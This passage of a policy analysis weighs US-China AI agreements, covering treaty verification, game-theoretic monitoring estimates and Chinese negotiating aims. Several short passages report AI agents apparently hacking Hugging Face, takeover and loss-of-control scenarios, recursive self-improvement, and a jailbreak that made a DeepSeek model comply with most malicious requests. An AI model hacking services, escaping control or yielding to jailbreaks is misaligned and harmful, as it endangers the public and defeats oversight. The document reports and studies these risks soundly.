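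Money is unlikely to be the obstacle. Kokotajlo estimates that the initial equipment would cost under $10 billion and that each new data centre would cost 0.1–1% more. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one device for existing chips in less than two years, and that inspectors with enough physical access could often take its place until then. The simplest check is to confirm that a data centre's power is off, but Plan A and the MIRI treaty would both let companies keep running existing models, so inspectors would still have to distinguish that work from training.

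### Interviews, whistleblowers and small experiments

Some of the people working on a secret project may reveal it. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new technology, but Baker and colleagues warn that their success depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) proposes offering informants money and asylum for their families. The proposal is modelled on an American programme for reporting financial fraud, which gives informants 10–30% of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Chinese engineers who inform would presumably take a much greater risk than American bankers who report fraud.

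The Chemical Weapons Convention also has useful precedents. Its inspectors may interview a site's staff, and any member can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country. No country has ever demanded one, perhaps because a mistaken accusation is embarrassing.

Small-scale research is the activity most likely to escape notice. Scher cites a study of the new methods behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of those methods with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips, and Scher knows of no way to find every group of chips that small. However, many ideas that work in a small experiment fail in a large model, so researchers eventually need a larger cluster, which is easier to detect. Scher guesses that making the research illegal would cut the effort to 1–10% of its earlier level. Even if that guess is far too hopeful, a ban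 could slow progress considerably without stopping it.

### Whether McGuire is right

McGuire, once the State Department's lead expert on arms control with Russia, thinks any AI agreement with China "would be impossible to verify". He doesn't discuss the technical methods. He argues mainly from Beijing's intentions and its record on arms control.

McGuire is right that limits on training can't yet be verified. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) concluded that governments couldn't yet verify rules about what data centres compute. But they thought five years of serious work would make it possible, even if developers could spread training across many small sites. McGuire also assumes in his own strategy that detection can improve. He expects that if the American lead were much larger, China would keep an agreement for fear that superior American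 AI would catch it cheating. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that no agreement could ever be verified.

### How much monitoring an agreement needs

Even good inspectors may find a violation too late. If China secretly broke a pause, Washington would have roughly as long to respond as China needed to catch up, minus the time American companies needed to restart. Gan calculates how much monitoring would make cheating unattractive within that time, and whether both countries would pay for it.

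The calculation uses the payoffs from Gan's game between the two governments. Each gets 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it advances undetected and 1.0 if both race. If the other side catches a cheat in time, it restarts and both end up racing. With a probability *p* of timely detection, cheating is therefore worth

1.0*p* + 3.2(1 − *p*)

This equals 2.5, the payoff from keeping the agreement, when *p* is 0.7/2.2, or 32%. Above that, cheating doesn't pay on average.

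If inspectors would uncover a secret programme at an average rate of *m* findings a month, their chance of finding it within a window of *w* months is 1 − *e*^(−*mw*). That chance reaches 32% when *mw* is 0.383. The window is 12 months at the start of a pause, so to reach 32%, *m* has to be 0.032, or an average of one finding every 31 months.

Monitoring also has to be worth its cost. In Gan's example, each country gains 1.5 by cooperating instead of racing, and monitoring costs each of them 27*m*, where *m* is the number of findings a month. Neither would therefore accept more than 1.5/27 = 0.056 findings a month. At that rate, inspectors need 0.383/0.056, or about 6.9 months, to have a 32% chance of catching a cheat. The agreement can last only while the response window is at least that long.

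### The agreement clock

The window shrinks even if both countries obey the agreement. Neither trains stronger models during the pause, but both keep adding chips, so a secret programme that starts later can move faster. Gan calls this the agreement clock:

| Months since the pause began | China's catch-up time (months) | Findings a month needed to deter cheating | Payoff from cooperating, after monitoring costs |
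|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.044 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Racing is worth 1.0, so by month 24 both countries would rather race than keep an agreement with enough monitoring. The agreement stops being worthwhile at month 18.9. A detection standard that was strict enough at the start can also become too lax. Finding a violation within ten months would be soon enough on the first day, but a year later China could catch up in 8.6 months.

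The terms of the deal and the balance between the two countries change the date a great deal:

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation holds |
|---|---|
| No change | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same amount of safety research, and verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never starts |
| American companies need two months to restart | 10.9 |
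| Compute doubles every three months, not six | 10.9 |
| China gets 41% of its progress from spillover, not 81% | 2.5 |
| The countries start level, and a 12-month advance is decisive | 12.4 |
| The countries start level, and a six-month advance is decisive | Never starts |

Matched safety research helps because it makes the pause safer, which gives each country more to lose by cheating. Gan assumes that it cuts the chance of catastrophe during a mutual pause from 10% to 6.8%. With cheaper monitoring, the limit is 31.8 months because the example pause lasts 36 months, and after month 31.8 a cheating country no longer has time to catch up before the scheduled restart.

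These dates don't forecast how long a treaty would last, because Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost as illustrations. Cooperation holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4 if the chance of catastrophe in a race is 80%, as in Gan's main simulation, and it ends almost as soon as it begins if the chance is 28%. Being overtaken may also matter less than the game assumes. In the simulation, China could cheat from the first day while the United States waited the full 36 months, and American companies would still be first to build AI that surpassed human scientists. A temporary Chinese lead would hurt Washington only if Beijing could use it quickly, for example in hacking.

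The direction of the result is more reliable than the dates. As long as compute keeps growing, a long pause needs better monitoring at the end than at the beginning. That is a problem for Plan A, which would let Chinese companies catch up and then pause for five years. Its defenders can reply that by then the two governments would have had several years to install devices and make checking cheap.

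### Why a 32% chance of detection may not be enough

In Gan's game, a 32% chance of catching a breakout in time is enough to deter a government that weighs the odds, even though the chance of missing it is 68%. An American president would have to be confident that Chinese leaders saw the payoffs the same way. If they valued a successful breakout at 4 instead of 3.2, deterring them would require a 50% chance of timely detection.

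A cautious government might want a breakout to have no more than a 10% chance of succeeding. At the start of the pause, monitoring would have to produce 0.19 findings a month to achieve that. This is six times as many as deterrence requires and more than three times as many as either country would accept in the example. The most monitoring both would accept still leaves a breakout with a 51% chance of success.

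Using several methods together would make detection more likely. If three independent methods each had a 32% chance of catching a breakout in time, the chance that at least one would catch it would be 69%. But a state that hid its chips well and chose loyal staff might defeat all three at once.

Gan also assumes that every finding is true and visible to everyone. Real evidence might be an unexplained power reading or one frightened engineer's account. Washington would have to decide whether to restart a dangerous race on that basis, and every month spent arguing would leave it one less month to respond.

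### When openness threatens security

Gan's monitoring cost counts only the resources spent on monitoring. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the main obstacle to arms control is the military information that inspections reveal. A deal needs enough openness to catch cheating without giving the other side a military advantage. Inspectors who check a base for banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. Sometimes no level of openness meets both requirements, so no deal is possible even though both sides would be better off with one.

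Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's most striking case. After the 1991 Gulf War, it obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections because it thought the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. It wasn't hiding weapons programmes, but other countries couldn't be sure of that, and their doubts contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, while France wouldn't accept arms limits without them. The most successful agreement of that period covered only large warships, which spies could count. Coe and Vaynman find the same conflict in almost every arms negotiation of the Cold War.

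A full list of AI data centres would also be a list of targets. Suppose each country thought this exposure was as bad as losing 0.5 in Gan's game, a third of what it gains by cooperating. It would then accept at most 0.037 findings a month. The agreement would need a response window of at least 10.3 months, so it would last just under six months instead of nearly nineteen.

Technology might ease the conflict between verification and secrecy more for AI than it did for missiles. Harack and colleagues propose a data centre that both countries have verified, where software could check each side's records and report only whether that side had complied. Neither government would see the other's models. But such a centre wouldn't conceal where the chips were, and each side would have to trust the equipment. Beijing already worries about hidden flaws in Nvidia's chips, so it would be unlikely to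 welcome an American device that copied all the traffic in a Chinese data centre.

### Agreements that need little verification

Harack and colleagues rated several kinds of agreement in July 2025:

| Agreement | Could governments verify it in 2025? | After five years of serious work? |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender can tolerate some misuse | The same |
| Share AI chips | Yes, if the sender can tolerate some misuse | The same |
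| Pool resources for a common project | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate what data centres compute | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI weapons | To a very limited extent | To a limited extent |

By this rating, the pledge in Shenzhen to keep humans involved in military decisions is among the hardest to verify. Washington can accept that because it gave up so little, and the same is true of the nuclear pledge of 2024. An exchange of testing methods needs no inspectors, since each side can try the methods it receives. An incident channel is useful even if Beijing sometimes lies, as long as American officials don't treat a Chinese denial as proof.

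Most Cold War agreements covered weapons that each side could count without the other's help. The nearest equivalent in AI is a gigawatt data centre, which satellites can watch during construction. A cap on the number or size of such sites would need few inspectors, but it would be fairly weak, because a country could spread its chips over smaller buildings and outsiders would not know what the permitted sites were computing. Vaynman, in a later book, finds that rivals who had relied on informal understandings sometimes sign lightly monitored agreements like this when domestic politics makes the future uncertain.

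Stricter limits will have to wait for better verification tools, which the two countries could start developing now. New ways to verify missiles helped make the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty possible, according to Harack and colleagues. The Institute for Progress recommends using the existing AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. American and Chinese engineers could try to break the same network tap on a rack of ordinary chips that holds no secret model, long before either government decides whether to sign an agreement.

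## Find terms that both governments would accept

Even with good inspectors to check compliance, Beijing and Washington would each have to prefer an agreement's terms to carrying on without one. Chinese officials and scholars have published a good deal about what they want from talks on AI, and only part of it matches what American officials have offered.

### What Beijing wants

Relief from export controls comes first. After the summit in May 2026, researchers at Fudan University called advanced chips the most practical and most easily checked test of whether each side was sincere about AI talks. They didn't expect Washington to lift the controls all at once, but they objected to the revenue share and American testing it required for sales of Nvidia's H200. Accepting those terms, they wrote, could mean letting Washington profit from China's computing build-out and recognising American authority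 over the supply chain. Trump said that China had not approved purchases "because they chose not to". The researchers thought this kind of remark mistook the effect for the cause.

They want what they call fair market access, but they also think China is unlikely to build critical infrastructure on foreign supplies it considers unstable or insecure. That reluctance fits Beijing's rationing of the H200, and it makes American chips less useful in bargaining than they look.

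Beijing shows that it wants time to catch up mainly through the proposals it rejects. In September Dario Amodei of Anthropic called on AI companies to slow down, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. Guo Jiakun, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, responded by criticising fear-mongering and calling for "open and inclusive development", according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). An editorial in the state-run Global Times, quoted in Mint's *AI development pace debate grows*, more bluntly accused Amodei of trying to curb Chinese AI and shut China out of making the rules.

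Chinese experts made a similar argument at a forum in Hong Kong in early December. Gao Wen, who directs a large state laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI, said "Development is paramount", according to Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. This is hardly surprising, because China is behind and would stay behind for longer if everyone slowed down by the same amount.

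Washington would give up least by offering China equal standing. In May, Guo described the countries as "two leading AI powers", according to Xinhua. The official Chinese list of results from Xi's September visit refers to a relationship based on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity" (Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026)). Bessent had said before the May summit that the United States could discuss AI with China because "we are in the lead". Beijing will presumably not want to make a concession in response to a statement like that.

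The Chinese list also says the AI dialogue will cover benefits as well as risks. Beijing could use that wording to raise access to technology. McGuire, the former White House official who wants maximum pressure on China, would keep export controls off the agenda and discuss only safety.

### What Beijing fears

China's minister of state security published an essay on AI in September, in a magazine under the country's internet regulator. According to The Insider, a Russian-language news site relaying a Washington Post report, he complained that some countries use the advantages they have built up, and talk of national security, to restrict others' access to advanced technology. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reported that he also listed six main risks from AI, including one to the security of China's political regime. Beijing evidently worries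 about both AI and American restrictions.

Friedman thinks this is why Plan A, the proposal for a joint ceiling on AI capability, misjudges China. Plan A suggests that the Communist Party will change its position once it understands what superintelligence would mean. Friedman replies that Chinese leaders might fully understand the danger and still prefer a weaker AI industry that they control to a stronger international one that would expose their research, constrain their army and weaken the Party's control. The Party also regards technological self-reliance as essential to its security.

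Another fear concerns nuclear weapons. In the collection *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Qi Haotian warns that AI may help the stronger side find and destroy the other's nuclear forces. The weaker side might then feel that it had to use its weapons or lose them. China is much the weaker side, with about 500 warheads to America's 3,708, according to estimates cited by RSIS (2024), a research institute in Singapore. Qi suggests that mutual pledges not to use nuclear weapons first could help, but negotiating them would take the talks well beyond AI.

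Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, another contributor, writes that mutual transparency about nuclear weapons and other strategic capabilities will be difficult to achieve soon. He would start with less sensitive subjects, such as ways of classifying AI risks. His colleague Xiao Qian proposes better communication about major incidents and joint discussions of safety testing. Neither proposes limiting AI training or letting foreign inspectors into data centres. Their university takes part in unofficial talks with Americans, so they are probably among the people in China more willing to cooperate.

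### What happened in Geneva

The two governments held their first meeting on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. It followed months of preparation and produced no decisions or joint statement, according to China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024). Each side then published its own account.

The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) calls the discussion "candid and constructive". It says that the Americans stressed safe and trustworthy AI and raised concerns about misuse, "including by the PRC", but gives no examples. Keaten and Chan (2024), in *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China*, pointed to China's vast digital surveillance system, which relies partly on AI.

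The Chinese foreign ministry also described the exchange as constructive. In a translation by the newsletter Geopolitechs, the ministry says that China wants the United Nations to lead on AI governance and that it "expressed a stern stance on the U.S. restrictions and pressure". Keaten and Chan note that UN leadership could sideline the United States.

In McGuire's harsher account, Washington sent leading technical experts, who outlined the greatest shared risks, while Beijing sent diplomats, who complained about chip controls. But according to the official lists of participants, China's delegation also included people from its science and industry ministries, its economic planning agency and its internet regulator. Although a diplomat led it, the two Americans in charge, Tarun Chhabra and Seth Center, held policy jobs at the White House and the State Department. The lists don't show who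 spoke, though, and McGuire worked on this policy for Biden, so he may well know.

His former boss Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, remembers the meeting more kindly. Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, agrees that it produced no significant results but says that both sides identified critical areas of risk that needed more work. The two accounts are compatible, since a delegation can complain about chips and discuss accidents at the same meeting.

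The Chinese statement shows that Beijing treats AI safety and export controls as one subject, while Washington would like to keep them separate. RSIS thought it impossible to separate the AI talks completely from the rest of the US-China relationship. An American negotiator who refuses to discuss chips may therefore get a meeting but little agreement.

### China's record on arms control

McGuire sees Geneva as part of a longer pattern. China has long refused substantive arms control with the United States, and he says it has a poor record of keeping the commitments it does make, though he names none that it broke. He writes that leading Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and that they think Soviet concessions to Washington contributed to the Soviet Union's decline.

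Chinese leaders also never went through anything like the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. American and Soviet nuclear negotiations had achieved nothing until then, McGuire writes. Within nine months of the crisis, the two countries had agreed to set up a hotline and ban most nuclear tests.

Washington and Beijing did reach agreement in November 2024, when they issued a joint statement on human control of nuclear weapons. Sullivan says it took more than a year to negotiate. Russia had opposed similar wording in international bodies, so Beijing had to break with Moscow to agree to it. Jack Shanahan, a retired American general, credits years of quiet talks between experts outside government, according to KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026). Sarah Beran, Biden's top China official at the time, used the same kind of talks to float ideas for restarting the military dialogue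 that had broken down in 2022. The presidents agreed to restart it a year later.

McGuire considers the nuclear statement sensible but "likely a class of one". He sees no other military capability in which both countries would willingly give up the advantages of AI. The Shenzhen pledge on military decisions, made six months after he wrote, is only weak evidence against his view because it is so vague.

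Refusing to sign an agreement is different from breaking one. If both countries had frozen their nuclear arsenals at the numbers RSIS gives, China would have kept less than a seventh as many warheads as the United States. Almost any country in that position would have refused. China's record on arms control is therefore better evidence of which promises Beijing will make than of whether it keeps them. The 2015 pledge against commercial hacking is better evidence of whether Beijing keeps its promises, and it is not encouraging, since the improvement lasted only a year or two.

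Beijing also has reason to doubt Washington, and a Chinese official could easily make McGuire's argument in reverse. The Geneva talks lapsed when Trump returned to office, and Washington tightened its chip controls just before the Shenzhen summit.

### Two deals that would fail

Friedman's objection to Plan A is that Washington would reject terms that let China catch up, and Beijing would see a frozen American lead as containment. The objection rests on the wider point that governments facing a common danger can still disagree about who keeps the lead, who sees the research and who sets the limits. Better inspections wouldn't resolve these disagreements, because neither government would be objecting to the risk of cheating.

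Friedman adds that Plan A assumes each government has the other's strengths. Beijing is good at directing companies, land and money, but much less suited to independent audits and honest disclosure of work linked to its army. American institutions are better at that kind of openness, but a president can't simply take command of private laboratories. Congress controls spending, courts protect property, and the Senate has to approve formal treaties. Other governments, including those of Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, would also have demands. Friedman notes that even Plan A gives the agreement about a 48% chance of collapsing or being seriously impaired within ten years.

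Still, between letting China draw level and freezing the American lead, there are deals in which China gains some ground and the United States keeps some of its advantage. Whether both governments would accept one depends on what each expects to get from a race.

### How much room there is for a bargain

Gan's payoffs for pausing and racing can be turned into a small bargaining problem. The arithmetic that follows uses Gan's illustrative values but is not Gan's own. Gan gives each country half of the strategic control, while here the split varies.

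Survival is worth 1 to each country and full strategic control is worth another 4. Under a deal, the chance of catastrophe is 10% and pausing costs 0.2. If the United States gets a share *x* of control, the deal is worth

0.9(1 + 4*x*) − 0.2

to Washington. A race costs 0.8 and carries a chance of catastrophe *p*. If Washington expects to end up with a share *y*, it values the race at

(1 − *p*)(1 + 4*y*) − 0.8

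Beijing makes the same calculation, with 1 − *x* as its share under the deal. Suppose Washington expects to win 0.8 of control in a race and Beijing expects to win 0.5. These shares add up to more than 1, so at least one government is too optimistic, as rivals often are.

If *p* is 40%, the race is worth 0.6 × 4.2 − 0.8 = 1.72 to Washington, and the deal beats that as long as *x* is at least 0.28. The race is worth 1.0 to Beijing, which will accept any *x* up to 0.92. The room for a deal shrinks quickly as the danger falls:

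| Chance of catastrophe in a race | American shares that both would accept | The same, if racing cost no more than pausing |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.28 to 0.92 | 0.45 to 0.75 |
| 20% | 0.52 to 0.75 | None |
| 10% | 0.63 to 0.67 | None |

If the risk from a race is 10%, a race is no more dangerous than a deal, and the only gain left to share is the money saved by not racing. In that case, a small rise in the share of control Washington expects from a race, from 0.8 to 0.84, would leave no split that both governments would accept.

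With these numbers, Friedman's two failing deals would also fail if both governments put the chance of catastrophe in a race at around 10%. Washington would reject an equal split unless it put that chance at about 21% or more. Beijing would reject a deal that gave the United States the 0.8 it expects unless Beijing put the chance at 26% or more. If both governments put it at 26% or more, they could sign either deal.

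Belief in the danger widens the range of terms both governments would accept. Confidence in the American lead narrows it, but only if Beijing doesn't share that confidence. If Beijing agreed that it would get 0.2 from a race, then at a 10% chance of catastrophe both governments would accept any American share from 0.63 to 0.97. If both expected an even race, the range would be 0.33 to 0.67, which is equally wide. A lead that both governments recognise changes who gets the better terms but doesn't make a deal harder to reach.

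McGuire's plan to widen the American lead first and negotiate afterwards relies on Beijing recognizing that lead. Beijing may not, even if the lead is clear to Washington. Chinese leaders saw how close Kimi K3 came to the American models in July and may expect that to happen again.

The two governments needn't agree about the danger either. Trump said in September that the idea of AI taking over was a "hoax", according to Mint. Beijing also rejects a slowdown, but the same article says China's internet regulator has issued a new safety framework that stresses the need to watch whether AI could outgrow human control. If Washington put the chance of catastrophe at 10% and Beijing put it at 20%, both would accept an American share between 0.63 and 0.75. On these figures, a deal would have to leave the United States clearly ahead, but by less than it expects after a race.

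This example is rough and leaves out the cost of monitoring, which would narrow every range. Nobody can measure a share of strategic control or write it into a treaty, so negotiators would have to bargain over things like chips, ceilings and access instead. The two countries value these things differently, which is an advantage over the shares in the example.

### What the two sides could trade

Lu Chuanying of Tongji University, writing in the collection by Xiao and colleagues, says that Chinese strategy documents don't use the term artificial general intelligence and that policy concentrates on spreading AI through the economy. This supports the view that Beijing cares most about adoption. If that view is right, a ceiling on the most capable models would restrict something Washington values more than Beijing does. In return, Washington could let China buy more chips for running finished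 models. Each government might then feel that it had received more than half of the benefit. But many of these chips can also train models, so the trade would need some of the checks on data centres that engineers are still testing.

The terms of sale might matter as much as the number of chips. Washington could drop its 25% cut and let a laboratory that both countries trusted test the chips outside the United States. It would lose some revenue but no technology. The change would also show whether the Fudan researchers are right that American conditions are what put Beijing off. If Beijing still left H200s in a Hong Kong warehouse, Washington would know that it was offering something China didn't much want.

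American politics might not allow it. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said after the May summit that it would be "dumb" to sell cutting-edge technology to a country that could copy it and leap ahead. Congress is moving towards tighter chip controls.

Friedman would begin with narrow obligations rather than the grand bargain, such as notifying each other about large data centres, giving limited access to declared civilian ones and running the same tests for catastrophic abilities. He would add conditional relief from export controls and make the early concessions reversible. Reversible concessions protect Washington if the deal fails, but the Fudan researchers say China won't depend on a chip supply that Washington can cut off at will. Friedman also recommends a period of notice, which would help a little. If each side had to give a year's warning before it stopped selling chips or rare earths,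 Chinese data centres and American carmakers could plan ahead.

A limit on AI systems that build their own successors may be the most promising restriction on development itself. In his latest essay, Amodei calls for a speed limit on this process, known as recursive self-improvement. Gao, who rejects a general slowdown, told the Hong Kong forum that restrictions should target systems that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals. These proposals differ, but they are closer to each other than the two governments' statements about slowing AI as a whole. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University warned at the same forum that developers may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it. A rule would therefore have to cover training as well as the finished system.

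The incident channel is further along, at least on paper. Gong Ke, who runs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, wants the two countries to agree on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents they must report. Washington would give up almost nothing by agreeing. The Chinese list from September included a promise of another exchange on AI in November, but Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng don't appear to have held a follow-up meeting on it in Shenzhen. Sullivan's team needed more than a year to agree with Beijing on one sentence about nuclear weapons, even though the two governments hardly disagreed on the subject.

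## Compare the deal with its alternatives and choose the moment

An agreement that gave up the American lead could still be worth signing if the alternative were worse. Negotiators call the best thing a party can do without a deal its BATNA, short for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement". People in Washington disagree about America's BATNA. Some want to pull further ahead of China, while others would slow down at home or sell China more chips. Several think their plan would lead to a better deal later.

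### Pull ahead first and negotiate later

McGuire sees three ways to make Beijing more willing to accept serious limits. Washington could loosen its chip controls, let China catch up and hope it then behaved well. It could wait for an AI disaster that frightened Chinese leaders into cooperating. Or it could tighten the controls until Chinese leaders saw a wide and growing American lead and regarded American AI as a grave threat. McGuire considers only the last course responsible. Beijing would then want a deal even if it put only modest limits on American AI.

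Anthropic argued for much the same course in May, though it aims for a lead of 12 to 24 months, where McGuire expects 18 to 24. In its favourable scenario for 2028, American companies release models that China cannot match until 2029 or 2030. Anthropic also argues that in a close race, companies in both countries would release models with less testing, and governments would hesitate to regulate them. Safety testing in China already looks limited. Anthropic says only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. When American government testers used a common trick to get round safeguards, one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

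Anthropic has a commercial interest in this plan, which would hold back its Chinese competitors and have the government promote American AI abroad. McGuire is partly defending his own work under Biden. Both may still be right, but neither says how large the lead must be before Washington makes an offer.

Pressure is also risky. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that the aggressive American approach could trigger a conflict and wreck progress towards a global safety framework. Beijing has been fairly restrained so far. It answered the November chip rule with threats and then extended its pause on the minerals ban. It might show less restraint if Washington closed every gap at once, and a cut in mineral supplies could hurt American carmakers and arms manufacturers long before the lead reached 18 months.

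### Spend the lead on safety work

The AI Futures Project's *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post by Nick Marsh, compares an agreement with what it calls Plan B. Under Plan B, the US government would help build a lead of at least a year and develop the most capable AI that people could still control. American developers would then "burn the lead" by ceasing to build more capable systems and using the ones they had for alignment research until China drew close.

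Plan B doesn't depend on Beijing's word. In Gan's simulation, a one-year American pause made a catastrophe much less likely, provided the danger ended when the first country finished. But Marsh finds no good way out of such a race:

- The United States could use AI it still controlled to impose its will on China and everyone else.
- It could hand control to superhuman AI that it didn't fully trust, in order to gain that power sooner.
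- China could see either of these coming and escalate, at the risk of a world war.
- The two countries could sign a deal after all, with higher stakes, less reliable information and years of extra chips to find.

Plan B also includes sabotaging Chinese projects that refuse to cooperate, which makes the third outcome more likely. It could concentrate power at home too, because leaders could cite strategic reasons for keeping the best models to themselves. Marsh thinks an agreement would roughly halve the risk of a takeover by AI or by a small group of people, compared with Plan B. No calculation supports that figure, though most of the AI Futures Project's staff tentatively share Marsh's preference for a deal. If Washington used its lead for a year of safety research and that proved too little, China would have caught up and there would still be no agreement.

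Marsh thinks two other courses are more likely than an agreement or Plan B. In one, a company worried about alignment gathers as much compute as it can and slows down later. In the other, the companies simply race. The actual alternative to a deal may therefore be much worse than the one its opponents have in mind.

### Slow down at home

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed slowing AI development in three steps. First, each frontier company would let outside evaluators work inside it with much the same access as its employees, as some bank supervisors do at banks. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Finally, those countries would try to coordinate with China and other authoritarian states.

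Amodei was worried that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that a group of OpenAI's AI agents had hacked Hugging Face. He wrote that within six to 12 months, a similar but more capable group might be able to take over the whole internet. He thought another year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk, because researchers can now study faults in real models that they once had to imagine.

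At the end of November, Amodei (2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside companies. A new model that advanced the frontier would have to wait 60 to 90 days before helping to build its successor. The government could also block a model's training or use if safety measures had not kept up with its abilities. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he still rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. To protect the American lead, he would stop shipments of chips and chipmaking tools to China and end its remote access to data centres, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

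Critics say this would help Beijing, as in Leavy's *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (2026). According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei himself writes that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A single 90-day wait equals a quarter to a half of that lead.

The loss would probably be smaller, because Chinese companies would also have less to copy. If an American company takes six months to build each model and the wait adds two or three more, its speed falls to 75% or 67% of what it was. In Gan's example, where the lead starts at 100 points, it would settle at about 69 or 58 points. If American companies later had to stop completely, China would need 9.8 or 8.9 months to catch up, compared with 12 without the waits. These figures overstate the loss, since staff could continue their research with the older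 model during the wait.

Lighter rules would reduce the American lead much less. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that safety laws would add 1–2% to the cost of training. With that added cost, a country that could have trained a model ten times as large as China's best could train one about 9.8 times as large. The estimate doesn't cover a government order to stop training, the part of Amodei's proposal most likely to use up the lead.

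Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and is preparing to go public. A leading company may well gain if the government makes everyone slow down. But Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and it now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on its successors. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions, but calls Anthropic's idea of good safety practice "still woefully inadequate".

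A more basic problem is that an American law doesn't slow a Chinese programme, which might also lose control of an AI. Amodei's last step is meant to deal with that, but he would ask Beijing to coordinate while cutting off the chips it wants most.

### Sell China more chips

Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (February 2026) takes up a question that Sullivan and Tal Feldman had asked in *Foreign Affairs* a month earlier, whether AI will accelerate towards superintelligence or level off for a long time. If superintelligence is close and needs the best chips, delaying China by a few years could decide the contest. If it isn't close, strict controls would mostly cut American suppliers out of the world's largest chip market and leave it to Huawei. Brookings thought progress had levelled off and therefore supported selling Nvidia's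 H200 to China.

Sullivan drew the opposite conclusion about the H200 and called Trump's decision to allow its sale to China "nuts". He and Feldman would tighten controls along the whole supply chain if superintelligence were within reach.

Events since February have weakened Brookings's claim that "AI scaling seems to have hit a wall." Amodei says that progress accelerated sharply from about the summer. In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. Alberto cites this in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* as a sign of how quickly AI is advancing. Superintelligence could still be far off, since success in mathematics doesn't guarantee it, but an apparent wall in scaling is no longer a good reason to think so.

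Nvidia would gain most directly from looser export rules, but the policy gives away access to chips that Washington could trade for limits on Chinese AI. Beijing has also kept most of the H200s out of the mainland, so the sales may not hold back Huawei.

### Work on safety separately

Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, thinks binding agreements with real force are probably out of reach for now. Under what Sheehan calls "AI safety in parallel", each country would reduce the risks of its own AI for its own security, whatever the other did. Officials and scientists would meet to share warnings and testing methods.

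Some methods for making models safer also make them more capable, so it matters which ones the United States shares. Sheehan would probably share a technique that made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable, even with an adversary. The United States could also learn from China, which has spent four years building a system for registering and testing AI models.

The meetings wouldn't require trust. If Chinese officials said they were testing for a dangerous ability, American experts could ask how, and could usually tell from the answers whether anyone had thought seriously about it. Without such contact, each side will probably assume the other has abandoned safety. Sheehan would end the talks if China offered safety work only in exchange for chips, because a government that saw safety as a concession would do the work half-heartedly.

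This is close to what the Trump administration is doing. On 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The dialogue requires little of either country and rules out no other option.

The approach may also achieve little. In Gan's simulation, sharing safety research during a full-speed race hardly lowered the chance of catastrophe when both programmes ran to completion. Sheehan concedes that it might not be enough, in which case the two governments would have to adapt quickly.

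### Why a stronger position can make a deal less likely

McGuire and Anthropic both assume that a larger American lead would improve the prospects for agreement. A country that expects to lose a race should want to stop it, so a larger lead makes China more eager for a deal. But it also gives Washington less reason to want one. Trump illustrated this as Xi's September visit ended, when he told reporters, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

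A larger American lead helps if Washington wants a deal and Beijing is stalling, but makes matters worse if Beijing is willing and Washington isn't. Marsh is therefore unsure whether policies that strengthen the American position are good or bad on balance, and opinions on export controls differ even within the AI Futures Project.

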